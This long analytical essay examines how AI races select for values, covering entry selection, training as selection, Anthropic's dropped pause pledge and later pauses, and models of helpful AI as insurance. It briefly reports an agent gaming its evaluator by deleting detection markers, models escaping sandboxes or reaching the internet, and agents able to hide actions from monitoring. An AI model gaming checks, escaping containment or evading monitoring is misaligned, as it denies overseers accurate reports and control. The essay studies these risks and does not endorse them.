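The few contenders in a final contest come from a much larger number of people, companies and states that might have tried. Most lack the money, computers or researchers, and others could enter but don't want to. Even a race that lasted only a week would begin with contenders already selected for having the resources and the desire to compete.

Selection for entry to the contest can be much stronger than selection by the contest itself. Suppose only the five most competitive of a thousand possible contenders enter. On average, they are about 2.9 standard deviations above the mean in competitiveness. If competitiveness correlates at 0.3 with willingness to deceive, the entrants average about 0.87 standard deviations above the mean on the latter. If the most competitive of the five then wins, the shift rises to about 0.97, so selection at entry accounts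 for about nine-tenths of it.

The final contest adds less here than the 0.35 in the earlier example because the five entrants are much closer in competitiveness than five random contenders would be. Narrowing a thousand possible contenders to five provides at most 7.6 bits of selection, and narrowing five to one provides at most 2.3 bits.

This calculation assumes that the same qualities help a contender to enter and to win. If entering takes skill at raising money but winning takes skill at building weapons, the contenders would differ more in the skill that decides the final contest, and that contest could add much more selection. It could also favor different values than entry did. Investors might prefer a founder who makes bold promises, while a final struggle between states might favor a leader whom allies trust.

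There is good evidence that money and talent restrict the field. Only three companies have led Epoch AI's Capabilities Index since March 2023, and almost no newcomer could match Anthropic's spending commitments. Roussel and colleagues justify a model with only two states by citing the concentration of computing infrastructure and talent. This evidence shows that selection is strict, but not which values help a contender survive it.

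Willingness to build advanced AI may be a more direct filter on values. Roussel and colleagues report that, in data from over 2,700 AI researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of disasters such as human extinction or permanent loss of control. If 40 per cent of the people able to found a leading laboratory were this worried, and worry made them half as likely as the others to do so, only 25 per cent of founders would be worried. This would lower the log-odds of a founder being worried by ln 2, or 0.69, about the same size of shift as seven rounds of growth with a 10 per cent advantage.

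The statements and actions of prominent people are mixed evidence for such a filter. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most influential researchers in the field, signed a statement in October 2025 calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe. People like them might have led a contender, but their fears would now discourage them. However, in 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. That year Elon Musk also founded xAI and signed a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems.

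Fear of AI doesn't stop everyone from building it. Some people may enter because they are afraid, hoping to build AI more carefully than a rival would. That would make worried people more common, not less, among founders than among researchers generally. Signing a public statement also takes little effort, and a founder who signs one may act no differently from a founder who doesn't.

No study appears to have compared the founders of leading AI companies with people who had similar skills and access to money but declined to found one. Such a comparison would help to show whether the people who started the race had unusual values.

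### Repeated rounds can leave the starting range

A single contest can't produce a value that no contender holds, but repeated rounds can if new variation keeps arising. Suppose a developer builds five variants of a sales agent, keeps the most competitive and builds five new variants of that one. If each new set varies as widely as the first, competitiveness rises by 1.16 standard deviations per round. After ten rounds it is up 11.6 standard deviations, far beyond anything in the original set. If willingness to deceive has a correlation of 0.3 with competitiveness in every round, it rises by about 3.5 standard deviations over the same ten rounds, to a level found in about one in 4,000 of the original population.

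This result depends on how widely the new variants differ. If they vary only a tenth as much as the original five, each round moves the agent a tenth as far, and all ten rounds move it no further than one contest among the original five. A company that makes small changes to a successful product could therefore go through many rounds without changing the product's values much.

Repeated rounds can also combine the best parts of different contenders. tsvibt considers a trait that is the sum of k equal, independent parts. Selecting the best version of each part and combining them shifts the trait √k times as far as selecting among whole candidates. In his example from genetics, a set of human chromosomes has 23 chromosomes, so choosing the best available version of each shifts the trait about 4.8 times as far as choosing the best complete set.

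Companies can do something similar when they copy one rival's training method and another's way of selling. If five companies each had nine independent, equally important parts, a company that combined the best version of every part would be 3 × 1.16 = 3.5 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.16 for the best existing company. In practice the parts wouldn't fit together as neatly, since a sales method that suits one model may not suit another. But a winner-take-all contest can only select a whole contender, so the winner keeps all its values, including those that made winning harder.

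### When values hardly affect who wins

A final contest can be decisive and still hardly select among values. This happens if r is close to zero, meaning that a contender's values barely predict its chance of winning.

Ability may matter much more than risk-taking. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team whose capability minus safety is highest wins, and the chance of disaster depends on the safety level it chose. If capability varies from 0 to 10, a team that abandons safety gains only a tenth of that range. But if capability varies from 0 to 0.1, almost any cut in safety could decide the race.

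In one version of their model, each team knows its own capability but not that of the others. The less capable teams then take the greatest risks, and the most capable team always wins. The winner is therefore at least as cautious as every other contender, so selection either favors caution or has no effect on it. More competitors can then make disaster less likely, which reverses the usual effect. Suppose a rival's success is half as bad for a team as a disaster. If capability varies from 0 to 1, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 56 to 72 per cent. If it varies from 0 to 5, the same change lowers the chance from 3 to 1.3 per cent, because a larger field makes it less likely that the winner is a weak team taking large risks.

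All the teams in this model want the same things to the same degree. Competition makes them cut safety, but it can't select among identical values. So a race can end with a reckless winner even though nothing has selected for reckless people.

Something similar could happen in a real race if the stakes are high enough to make everyone behave alike. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that fear of a rival's decisive advantage could lead otherwise responsible actors to cut corners and officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control. If the scrupulous and the unscrupulous take the same risks, scruples no longer reduce the chance of winning. A scrupulous winner might still use its victory differently, as long as the habits it acquired during the race didn't last.

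Risk-taking might also depend more on a contender's position than on its character. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which pairs of people played rival companies and chose safe or unsafe development in each round. A game lasted ten rounds on average, and whoever had made the most progress at the end won. If the title is accurate and falling behind drives people to take risks, a contender may be reckless only because it is losing, and might have been careful in the lead. This is weak evidence about real companies, whose leaders have more at stake than participants in a laboratory game and answer to advisers, investors and regulators.

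A low correlation between a trait and success among the finalists could also result from strong selection earlier. Gwern notes that the tallest basketball player is not the best one, although height helps. Most short people never become professionals, and the players who do are already so tall that other qualities often decide who is best. Similarly, if only ruthless companies can raise enough money to compete, the winner will be ruthless even if ruthlessness hardly affects which of them wins.

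## Adaptation without new generations: training, imitation and foresight

Contenders can change during a race without anyone replacing them. A company might drop a principle because it expects to lose by keeping it, copy a rival's profitable practice, or retrain its model. None of these changes requires a new round of selection, so even in a race with few rounds, the winner could end up very different from how it started.

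In 2004, Bostrom described one form of adaptation without new generations. A power that spends resources on art and play may foresee that more single-minded rivals will outgrow it, and cut that spending before it falls behind. The effects of selection would then appear at once, even if selection itself would have taken a long time to produce them.

Foresight can remove a value more completely in one year than selection would in fifty. In the earlier example, two powers grow by 10 and 8 per cent a year. After fifty years the slower one would still own two-sevenths of their combined wealth and still be spending on the things it values. If its leaders do this calculation in the first year and stop that spending, neither power spends anything on those things from then on.

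Leaders who use foresight can also give up the wrong values. Selection works against whatever actually slows a contender down, but leaders act on their predictions, which can be mistaken. For example, a company might give up caution that was winning it customers.

### Three speeds of adaptation

In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao (2026) compared three ways a population can adapt when its environment changes. In Darwinian evolution, individuals inherit a fixed behaviour, and the better-adapted ones leave more descendants. In Lamarckian evolution, individuals also learn and pass on what they learn. In agent-directed evolution, they also generate variants of their own behaviour and keep the one that an evaluator ranks highest. For AI, a generation can be any cycle that improves a model or agent.

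In the model, each individual chooses between two actions, a and b. Only one action succeeds in each generation, and it is the same one for everybody. Those who chose it have m offspring and the others have none. If action a succeeds with probability p, and a fraction f of a lineage chooses it, the lineage's average logarithmic growth per generation is

p × ln(m × f) + (1 − p) × ln(m × (1 − f)).

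Growth is highest when f equals p. A lineage that always chose the likelier action would do better in most generations, but it would die out the first time the other action succeeded. Lo and Zhao call the growth that a lineage loses by behaving differently from this optimum its "growth regret", which works out as

p × ln(p / f) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) / (1 − f)).

Lo and Zhao then change p from 0.40 to 0.60. One individual in 10,000 already has the behaviour that suits the new environment, while the rest still choose action a 40 per cent of the time. The majority's growth regret is 0.081, so the adapted minority grows about 8 per cent faster per generation in the long run. They run 200,000 simulations to find how many generations the whole population needs to reduce its loss of growth.

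| Loss of growth remaining | Selection alone | With inherited learning | With learning and one variant | With learning and five variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 125 | 11 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| 1% | 145 | 22 | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| 0.1% | 160 | 33 | 9.0 | 5.9 |

If a generation lasted seven weeks, reducing the loss to 1 per cent would take 19.5 years by selection alone, three years with inherited learning, and ten months with one variant per generation.

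The log-odds rule explains the first of these figures. The odds of the adapted type are multiplied by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, whenever action a succeeds, and divided by 1.5 whenever action b succeeds. Because action a succeeds three times out of five, the odds rise by a net factor of 1.5 every five generations on average. The adapted type has to reach about 90 per cent of the population before only 1 per cent of the loss remains. Starting from 1 in 10,000, that takes 29 net increases, or 145 generations, and the first 115 generations only bring the type to about half of the population.

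Selection alone is slow here because the adapted type starts out so rare. If it were ten times rarer, it would need about 28 more generations. If nobody had the new behaviour at the start, the population could never adapt, because Lo and Zhao leave out mutation.

When individuals can learn, it hardly matters how rare the better-adapted type is, because the majority can adapt without being replaced. In each generation, the majority closes 10 per cent of the gap between its own behaviour and the best behaviour, which is 0.60. After 22 generations it has moved from 0.40 to about 0.58, and it would have done so even if no individual had started at 0.60. In a race of 48 generations, selection alone would only raise the adapted type from 0.01 per cent of the population to about half a per cent.

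Learning has to be fairly effective to speed up adaptation. If the majority closes only 1 per cent of the gap per generation, the population takes 223 generations to adapt, longer than with selection alone. This is because the majority improves just enough to take away the adapted type's advantage before that type has spread.

The third mechanism depends on the strong assumption that every variant closes a random share of the remaining gap to the best behaviour, between zero and half. An agent that generates a single variant has nothing to choose between, so the whole improvement from 22 generations to 6.2 comes from this assumption rather than from testing. In the long run, one such variant per generation has the same effect as raising the learning rate from 10 to about 34 per cent of the gap. Choosing among five variants saves another two generations, and even an unlimited number couldn't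 bring the total below three.

Real search often goes in the wrong direction. If a variant were as likely to move away from the best behaviour as towards it, an untested variant would bring no progress on average, and the agent would need a reliable test to tell good variants from bad ones. The figure of 6.2 therefore applies to agents that already know roughly which way to change.

Lo and Zhao also say that an agent that cares only about speed should generate as many variants as it can, although each extra variant adds less than the one before. Their example is OpenAI's use of roughly 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question in mathematics. An agent that wants to keep costs down might stop at five. Contenders in a race have more reason to care about speed, which favors whoever has the most computing power.

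### Learning towards the wrong target

In another version of the model, the evaluator and the learning process both target the wrong behaviour. The agent approaches that behaviour as quickly as it would the right one, and adding variants only speeds this up.

Suppose the best behaviour is 0.60 but the evaluator aims at 0.55. Within a few generations, the majority recovers about 94 per cent of the growth it was losing, and the process looks like a success to the evaluator. Selection still favours the rare type at 0.60, but its advantage has shrunk to about half a per cent per generation, so it would need about 1,800 generations to grow from 1 in 10,000 to half of the population.

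Lo and Zhao give a real example from the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system whose agents rewrite their own code. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that evaluators used to detect when it had falsely claimed to have used a tool. This resembles the deception in Harris's model, except that the agent defeated an automated check instead of a human judge.

In Lo and Zhao's paper, the fastest-growing behaviour is always the one people want, but the two may differ in a race for control. A developer may want honest sales agents even though misleading ones would sell more. Training for honesty then aims at the "wrong" target in Lo and Zhao's sense, and if honesty slows growth only a little, selection might take hundreds of rounds to undo that training. Rapid learning can therefore protect a value or destroy it, depending on what the developer aims at and how much competition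 influences that choice.

### Training as selection inside one model

Training can change a model's behaviour a great deal between releases. In reinforcement learning, a common form of training, a model attempts a task many times, and a program or a second model scores the attempts. An update to the model's parameters then makes high-scoring kinds of behaviour more likely. The attempts are the variants, and successful ones gain a larger share of the model's later behaviour without any model having to fail in the market.

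The log-odds rule applies to a simple version of this process. Suppose a model misleads a customer in one conversation out of 10,000, and each update raises the odds of misleading by 1 per cent because misleading earns a slightly higher score. After 1,000 updates, the model misleads in about two-thirds of conversations. A developer can make thousands of updates before a release. If selection acted among models instead, an equally rare type with a 10 per cent advantage per round would need about 97 releases to reach half of the population.

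This kind of training is also slower when the desired behaviour is rare, because a score can only reinforce behaviour that the model produces. A behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 attempts appears about a hundred times in a million. Developers can avoid the delay by training the model on written examples of what they want, even if it has never behaved that way. Training on examples is closer to Lo and Zhao's inherited learning, which they compare to training.

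Competition affects training by changing what the score rewards. If a company scores its sales agents by completed sales, training will favor misleading customers whenever that helps close a deal. If the company also checks what the agents say and deducts points for false statements, training will discourage misleading customers. A company that is losing business to a pushier rival could drop the deduction in an afternoon, and its next model might routinely mislead customers. The rival's success would have changed how the company's model behaves, even though no company or product had disappeared.

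However, competition can influence training only when the developer decides what to reward, so thousands of updates towards a fixed objective don't amount to thousands of rounds of competition. If the developer keeps the same objective for five years, market pressure can't change the model through training during that time. The number of updates limits how quickly training can carry out the developer's decision, but once the model behaves as the objective rewards, further updates change little.

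### Copying rivals

Companies can also copy a rival's practice before the rival outgrows them. Suppose one company in a hundred uses a profitable but misleading sales method. If it grows 10 per cent faster than the others and nobody copies it, companies using the method will have about 1.6 per cent of the market after five rounds. If 30 per cent of the remaining companies copy it in each round, more than 80 per cent of companies will be using it by then. Unlike foresight, copying needs at least one visible example, so a company that keeps its methods secret slows the spread.

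Costly restraint can spread in the same way. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls this a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic. He says once a few have done so, the other companies almost always take more interest in that practice. He concedes that the method works best for the leading company and that staying in the lead also speeds up the field.

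The only evidence here is Amodei's own account, and thezvi raises two doubts about it in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Recruits may praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would lead rivals to overestimate how much it matters. Anthropic's example may also draw others into the race towards superintelligence as well as the race towards responsible practices. If even the best company's precautions are inadequate, as thezvi believes, the gains in responsible practices don't make up for the added racing towards superintelligence.

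### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In 2026, while it was still one of the leading competitors, Anthropic gave up a commitment that could have slowed its development. The commitment was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks that dates from September 2023. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the old policy set levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require, and included a commitment to pause. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would have had to stop training if a model reached a certain threshold, unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe.

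Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February without that pledge. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy's argument against pausing alone. If only one developer stopped, the least careful of its rivals would determine how fast the field moved, and the more responsible companies could no longer carry out safety research.

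This is close to the behaviour Bostrom described. No rival had driven Anthropic out of the race, but the company expected to fall behind if it paused, and it gave up the commitment without testing that expectation.

It is harder to say whether Anthropic abandoned a principle. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity points out that the company had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The employee accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. A commenter disputes that this was only an impression, because Anthropic staff had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. If the employee is right, the original pledge already allowed for the competitive pressure that later ended it.

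thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders considered the commitments broken. Many also expected Anthropic to keep making some effort on safety, but nothing that would interfere much with its business.

The policy also shows how quickly an organisation's rules can change while the organisation continues. The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* lists nine versions, five of them from 2026, all within 19 weeks. Some revisions may have been minor, and the list of dates doesn't show which made the policy stricter or weaker.

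### The pauses that followed

Leading companies paused training later in 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In September the company again paused training of its most capable models because a research model had used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October.

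*ChatGPT Turns 4* (The Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that OpenAI later said the September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. But both pauses followed security failures, and a company that cared only about profit might also stop training a model it couldn't contain, if only to avoid lawsuits and regulation. The pauses are evidence that competition had not made OpenAI ignore an obvious danger, but they are weaker evidence that it was willing to lose ground to competitors for the sake of a value.

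In September, Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and OpenAI followed. Restraint spread here by imitation, without needing a round of selection. By December, thezvi thought the commitment had "not entirely survived contact with reality". Both companies had let evaluators in but given them less access than promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood Research, a safety organisation, still found several vulnerabilities inside OpenAI, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring.

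On 30 November, Anthropic announced its own delay. Scripps News, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company had moved the early training of its next model from November to January and paused the general release of new advanced models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the delay would last at least six weeks and could be extended if safety and security had not improved enough by January. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff from building models to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others.

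This is stronger evidence than OpenAI's pauses, because Amodei said that no safety or security incident had caused the delay. But Anthropic had regained first place on Epoch AI's index earlier that month, and its quarterly revenue was well above OpenAI's. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a contender that is ahead has more room for caution, so a pause by the leader is weak evidence of what the same company would do from second place.

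The delay may not have hurt Anthropic much. In Gan's model of three laboratories, falling six weeks further behind lowers a laboratory's odds of beating a rival to the commercial prize by about a tenth, roughly the same as one round of growth against a rival with a 10 per cent advantage. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement. Unconfirmed rumours of a breakthrough in code-breaking had also circulated that weekend and may have contributed to the rise, but investors at least didn't punish the delay. If investors reward caution, caution can be a competitive advantage.

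Critics were also putting pressure on Anthropic. A coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that the company was not a safe AI laboratory, and more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading.

A smaller measure in the same announcement could have more effect on selection. Anthropic will try waiting 14 days before it uses a newly trained model for research on future models, and Amodei proposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for the industry. Either wait would set a minimum length for each round in which one model helps build the next. An 18-month takeoff would have room for at most 39 rounds with a 14-day wait, nine with a 60-day wait, or six with a 90-day wait.

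In 2026, Anthropic dropped a binding commitment in February but chose a voluntary delay in November, so the year's events don't show a steady loss of restraint. The delay doesn't restore that commitment, though, because a company that pauses at its own discretion can decide not to next time.

### Changed conduct and changed values

A contender can behave as competition demands without changing its values. Bostrom allows for this when he describes eudaemonic agents in a struggle for resources. He writes that some might survive only by losing their humane inclinations, which would be a change in values, while others might still have those inclinations but need to keep them "perpetually suppressed" to stay competitive.

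Suppose one power spends part of its wealth on art throughout the race, a second plans to do so after it has won, and a third cares only about growth. Competition puts only the first power at a disadvantage, because it is impatient. The second loves art too, but it keeps pace with the third by waiting. If the second power wins, the only art lost is what it would have made during the race.

With this reply, much of the timing argument still holds. Foresight, imitation and training might make every contender race equally hard within a year, but the winner's long-term aims could remain close to its original ones.

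Some values can't be postponed until the race is over, however. A company can put off building hospitals until it has won, but if it thinks deceiving its customers is wrong, it can't deceive them for ten years and honour the principle afterwards. A promise to pause dangerous training can't be postponed either if the company considers such training wrong in itself, since the promise only has a purpose while the race continues. If the promise was only a means of reducing the total danger from AI, the company could drop it without changing its values, which is in effect what Anthropic argues in its policy.

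Values that nobody acts on may also be hard to pass on. If a fifth of a company's staff leave every year, less than a quarter of the original staff are left after six and a half years. Their replacements will have learned how the company competes, but they may never have seen it act on its founders' other aims. Similarly, two models that behave identically in training get identical scores even if their aims differ, so the score doesn't directly protect the aim that the developer hoped to preserve.

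In a footnote, Bostrom suggests a safeguard he calls a safety pact. Before an agent modifies itself, it gives others it trusts the power to reverse any change it would not have approved of beforehand. An upload could appoint a copy of itself to do this. A company might give its board a similar veto, and a developer might keep an older model to review newer ones. The overseers would have to resist the competitive pressure that caused the change, and a contender in a close race would have a reason to get rid of them.

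The clearest way to tell whether a contender has suppressed its values or lost them is to see whether it returns to its earlier conduct when competitive pressure eases. The pressure could ease if rivals fall far behind or if a law imposes the same restraint on everyone. A contender that gave up a principle only because it had to should then readopt it, accepting some disadvantage, while one whose values have changed would probably find new reasons to keep acting as it did under pressure.

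Anthropic blamed competition and the lack of regulation for the loss of its pledge. Amodei now wants laws that would limit how fast AI can improve itself, and OpenAI wants shared standards that would keep cautious laboratories from being disadvantaged. Both positions fit the view that the companies still want more safety than competition allows. But a company gives up little by supporting a law that isn't close to passing, and a leading company may also benefit from rules that slow everyone down.

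thezvi would like Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all relevant parties. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", and one of his reasons is that authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. The question sets that reason aside, so the answer would reveal more about what he values than his opinion of a pause by Anthropic alone. He also promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. thezvi finds no explanation of why the company would notice in time, or why it would then keep the promise.

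EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic is planning a policy on the speed of AI development. The policy may soon provide a more concrete test of whether the company's values have changed or only its circumstances. If it sets conditions under which Anthropic must stop even while its rivals continue, the company will have restored some of what it gave up in February. If every condition depends on what rivals do, the question will remain open.

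Developers can test AI models more directly than anyone can test a company. They can copy a model, tell the copy that it no longer has any competitors, and compare its behaviour with the original's. They can repeat this with many instructions and at every stage of training. The comparison is only reliable if the model doesn't recognise the test, since a model that was hiding its aims could behave the way its developers hoped it would.

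## What a long period with many competitors changes besides the number of rounds

A twenty-year race would differ from a two-year race even if both had the same number of rounds. Twenty years is long enough for new companies to enter, prices to fall and governments to pass laws, whereas in two years the contenders and rules would mostly stay the same. Some of these changes are bad for values that cost money to keep, while others let people decide what competition will reward.

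### Thin margins in a crowded market

A longer period gives newcomers more time to appear and supply the variation that selection needs. In the earlier example of ten laboratories that devote between 5 and 20 per cent of their computing power to safety, selection can't push the average below 5 per cent until some company devotes less than that. If a company willing to do so has a one-in-ten chance of appearing each year, the chance that at least one appears is 19 per cent in two years and 88 per cent in twenty. A new company can build on a strong existing model and compete on price, since the best open-weight models recently trailed the best closed ones by about four months.

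A company with few competitors can afford precautions that it could not afford in a crowded market. Suppose a service costs 90 dollars to supply, and another 10 dollars would make it safer in ways that customers don't notice. If two companies dominate the market, they might charge 130 dollars. A company that spends the extra 10 dollars then makes 30 dollars on each sale, which is less than its rival's 40 but enough to stay in business. If twenty companies compete and the price falls to 92 dollars, the careful company loses 8 dollars on each sale while the careless ones make 2. It has to drop the precaution, find customers who will pay for it, or close.

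Laboratories may still choose to race even when there are only two of them. In Gan's model, two racing laboratories go more slowly than four or five, but still much faster than laboratories under a common rule. A long race may also have few competitors. If the cost of training a leading model rises faster than the money newcomers can raise, the same three companies might compete for decades.

*Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* discusses an extreme version of the crowded market, taken from Scott Alexander's essay "Meditations on Moloch". AI systems can copy themselves very quickly, so their numbers might grow until each has barely enough resources to keep running. Economists call this Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who argued that population growth tends to drive wages back down. An AI system in that position would have nothing to spare for values that don't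 help it compete. Millidge points out that this argument assumes the values people care about don't help AI systems compete.

Most people have escaped this condition for now because the world economy has grown faster than the population. Bostrom attributes this partly to children taking years to grow up and partly to people wanting fewer children than they could support. Neither limit applies to software. If the economy doubled in a year while the number of AI workers doubled every month, output per worker would end the year at 1/2,048 of its starting level. Assadi suggests that modern prosperity may be a short break between two Malthusian eras.

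Good values might be at a disadvantage even without such poverty. In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, Carlsmith considers "locust-like" value systems that care only about growing and consuming resources as fast as possible. A power with better values could remove part of the disadvantage by saving its art until after victory, which would let it grow as fast as a locust-like power. But it would still have to make sure that its successors share its values, whereas a locust-like power may not care what its successors want as long as they spread. A developer that spends one week in every eight checking whether its new model has kept the old one's values makes an eighth less progress than a rival that skips the check, and it loses more weeks the longer the race lasts.

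### Changing what competition rewards

Bostrom considers two ways to protect eudaemonic agents, the ones that still spend time on things like love and art. People could prevent harmful variants from arising or change the conditions that make them successful.

Encryption and error-correcting codes could prevent almost all copying errors. But preventing the changes that come from growth and learning might require a society that never experiments or reorganises, which Bostrom considers undesirable in itself. He would use prevention only in particular cases, for example with a law against building powerful AI with goals hostile to human values.

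The alternative is to alter the fitness function, the relationship between a type's traits and how fast it spreads. Laws and social attitudes are already part of this relationship. Bostrom gives the example of an upload that hands its mental functions over to specialised modules. A ban would stop this outsourcing even where it is most productive, so he prefers to tax it and subsidise minds that keep their functions together. Outsourcing would then continue where it brings the greatest returns, and the tax could be high enough for eudaemonic agents to thrive.

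The log-odds rule gives the size such a tax would need to be. If one type grows 10 per cent faster per round, a tax that cuts its growth factor by about 9 per cent (one-eleventh) removes the advantage. If the tax cuts it by 15 per cent, the other type grows about 7 per cent faster per round.

The policy doesn't have to make eudaemonic agents the fittest type everywhere. Many single-minded agents would be harmless or useful, as other species are to people today. Bostrom worries only about those that would reduce the total resources available to eudaemonic agents. For example, robots without feelings might own a growing share of the world while making everyone else richer.

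Bostrom doubts that the market would make such a policy unnecessary, even though people who value art can pay for it themselves, because single-minded agents could steal from the others or influence governments to pass laws in their favor. The eudaemonic agents' values might also drift over time. Even if neither happened, the survival of eudaemonic life would be a public good. A million people may all want it to survive, but each knows that one contribution makes almost no difference, so too few contribute.

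Bostrom thinks only a singleton could maintain such a policy, because a state that adopts it alone would fall behind the others. Assadi adds that a group of states might be able to maintain it by agreement. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, prevented overfishing by enforcing their own rules, without an outside authority. They limited the number of licences and divided the water into numbered spots. Each fisher drew a starting spot by lot and moved along by one every day. States have also worked together to limit chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

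An agreement to give up an advantage in AI would be harder to enforce, since a party that cheated might win the whole race. Assadi discusses a proposal for states to deposit large sums of money they would lose if they broke a treaty. Another idea is for rivals to jointly build machines that enforce their agreements automatically, but each side would have to trust the code. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants wrote innocent-looking software to cheat an imaginary nuclear inspection. The winning program could report an object with very little nuclear material as a genuine weapon, so a state could take credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

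Such arrangements take years to design and negotiate, so a long race leaves more time to put them in place. It also gives companies that would lose from the rules more time to grow and lobby against them. Five years of delay means about 37 seven-week rounds. By then, a type that began at 1 per cent of the market with a 10 per cent advantage per round would have about 26 per cent, and legislators would find it harder to tax than at the start.

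### When competition rewards usefulness

Competition might reward good behaviour even without special taxes or treaties. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that animals became selfish because they competed for resources, whereas AI succeeds by satisfying its human users. On this view, neither selection nor training would give AI a desire for power, and more rounds of selection would make it more submissive, or even sycophantic.

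The argument is plausible for a personal assistant whose owner can easily replace it. It is weaker when the user's interests conflict with someone else's. A sales agent that harms customers by misleading them is still useful to the company that runs it. A military planning system might please its users by helping them defeat everyone else. An AI system that has no selfish goals could still help its owners take control.

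Bostrom considers another way competition could protect some things people value. A peacock's tail is a burden that only a healthy bird can carry, so it is a reliable sign of health. People may use humour, music and parties in a similar way to show intelligence or wealth. Future minds might keep these activities because they attract allies. But he gives several reasons to doubt this. Many such displays in nature come from sexual selection, but uploads might not reproduce sexually. An auditor might verify an upload's abilities more efficiently than a poem could display them. And some displays are simply wasteful, such as the ceremonies in which rival Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest destroyed their own wealth.

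### Helping people as insurance

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) works out when selection would favor AI that helps people even though helping slows its growth. In the model, members of an AI lineage share trained parameters, data and equipment, so one failure can disable all of them at once. People then restore some of the disabled systems, and if they mainly restore the ones that helped them, helping acts as insurance against such failures.

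Suppose a shared failure happens once in every 20 generations. In a normal generation, a self-directed system leaves 2 successors and a helpful one leaves 1.8, because helping reduces its growth by 10 per cent. After a failure, people restore every helpful system and no others, and no system can restore itself.

A lineage whose members are all self-directed grows fastest at first and then disappears in the first failure. If all its members help, the lineage survives every failure intact but grows more slowly. If half of them help, it grows by a factor of 1.9 in each normal generation and loses half its members in a failure. After 19 normal generations and one failure, this mixed lineage is about 40 per cent larger than the one in which all members help. The mixed lineage leaves more successors in the long run even if the AI systems don't understand why.

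In general, let p be the chance of a shared failure in each generation and c the fraction of growth that helping costs. Let s be the accuracy of human restoration, so that people restore a helpful system with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s. Finally, let a be the AI's ability to restore itself, measured as a fraction of what human restoration provides. The share of helpful behaviour that selection favors is then

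p/c − (1 − p) × (1 − s + a) / (2s − 1),

with any result below 0 or above 1 rounded to that limit. The first term is the value of the insurance. The second is larger when people restore the wrong systems or when AI can recover without them.

The table uses the same failure rate and cost as the example.

| Accuracy of human restoration | AI's ability to restore itself, relative to human help | Helpful share that selection favors |
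|---|---|---|
| 100% | none | 50% |
| 90% | none | 38% |
| 80% | none | 18% |
| 74% | none | 0% |
| 100% | 25% | 26% |
| 90% | 25% | 8% |
| 100% | 53% | 0% |

So dependence on people isn't enough to make AI helpful. If people restored all systems equally, helpful systems would give something up by helping and get nothing extra in return. The same is true if helpful AI makes society richer and every AI lineage benefits equally.

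People can strengthen the incentive by also rewarding helpful systems in normal times, for example with more computing power. If helping reduces a system's growth by 10 per cent and people can tell which systems are helpful with 90 per cent accuracy, a reward worth 12.5 per cent of normal growth makes up for the loss. Selection then favours helping all the time. This is close to Bostrom's proposal to subsidise the kinds of mind people want to keep.

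### How much helpfulness would be enough

Selection may favour some helpful behaviour but too little for people to survive. In Lo and Zhao's model, helpful AI increases human population growth and self-directed AI reduces it, and both effects become stronger as AI becomes more common. Human survival then requires a minimum share of helpful behaviour. Because nobody has good estimates of the model's quantities, Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 random combinations of values for each set of assumptions. In the baseline set, the chance of a shared failure ranged from 0.1 to 5 per cent per generation, the disadvantage of helping from 2 to 50 per cent, and the required share from 10 to 90 per cent.

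| Assumptions | Draws in which selection favors enough helpfulness |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.4% |
| More frequent shared failures | 11.9% |
| More accurate restoration | 10.4% |
| Lower cost of helping | 20.1% |
| Lower required share | 5.5% |
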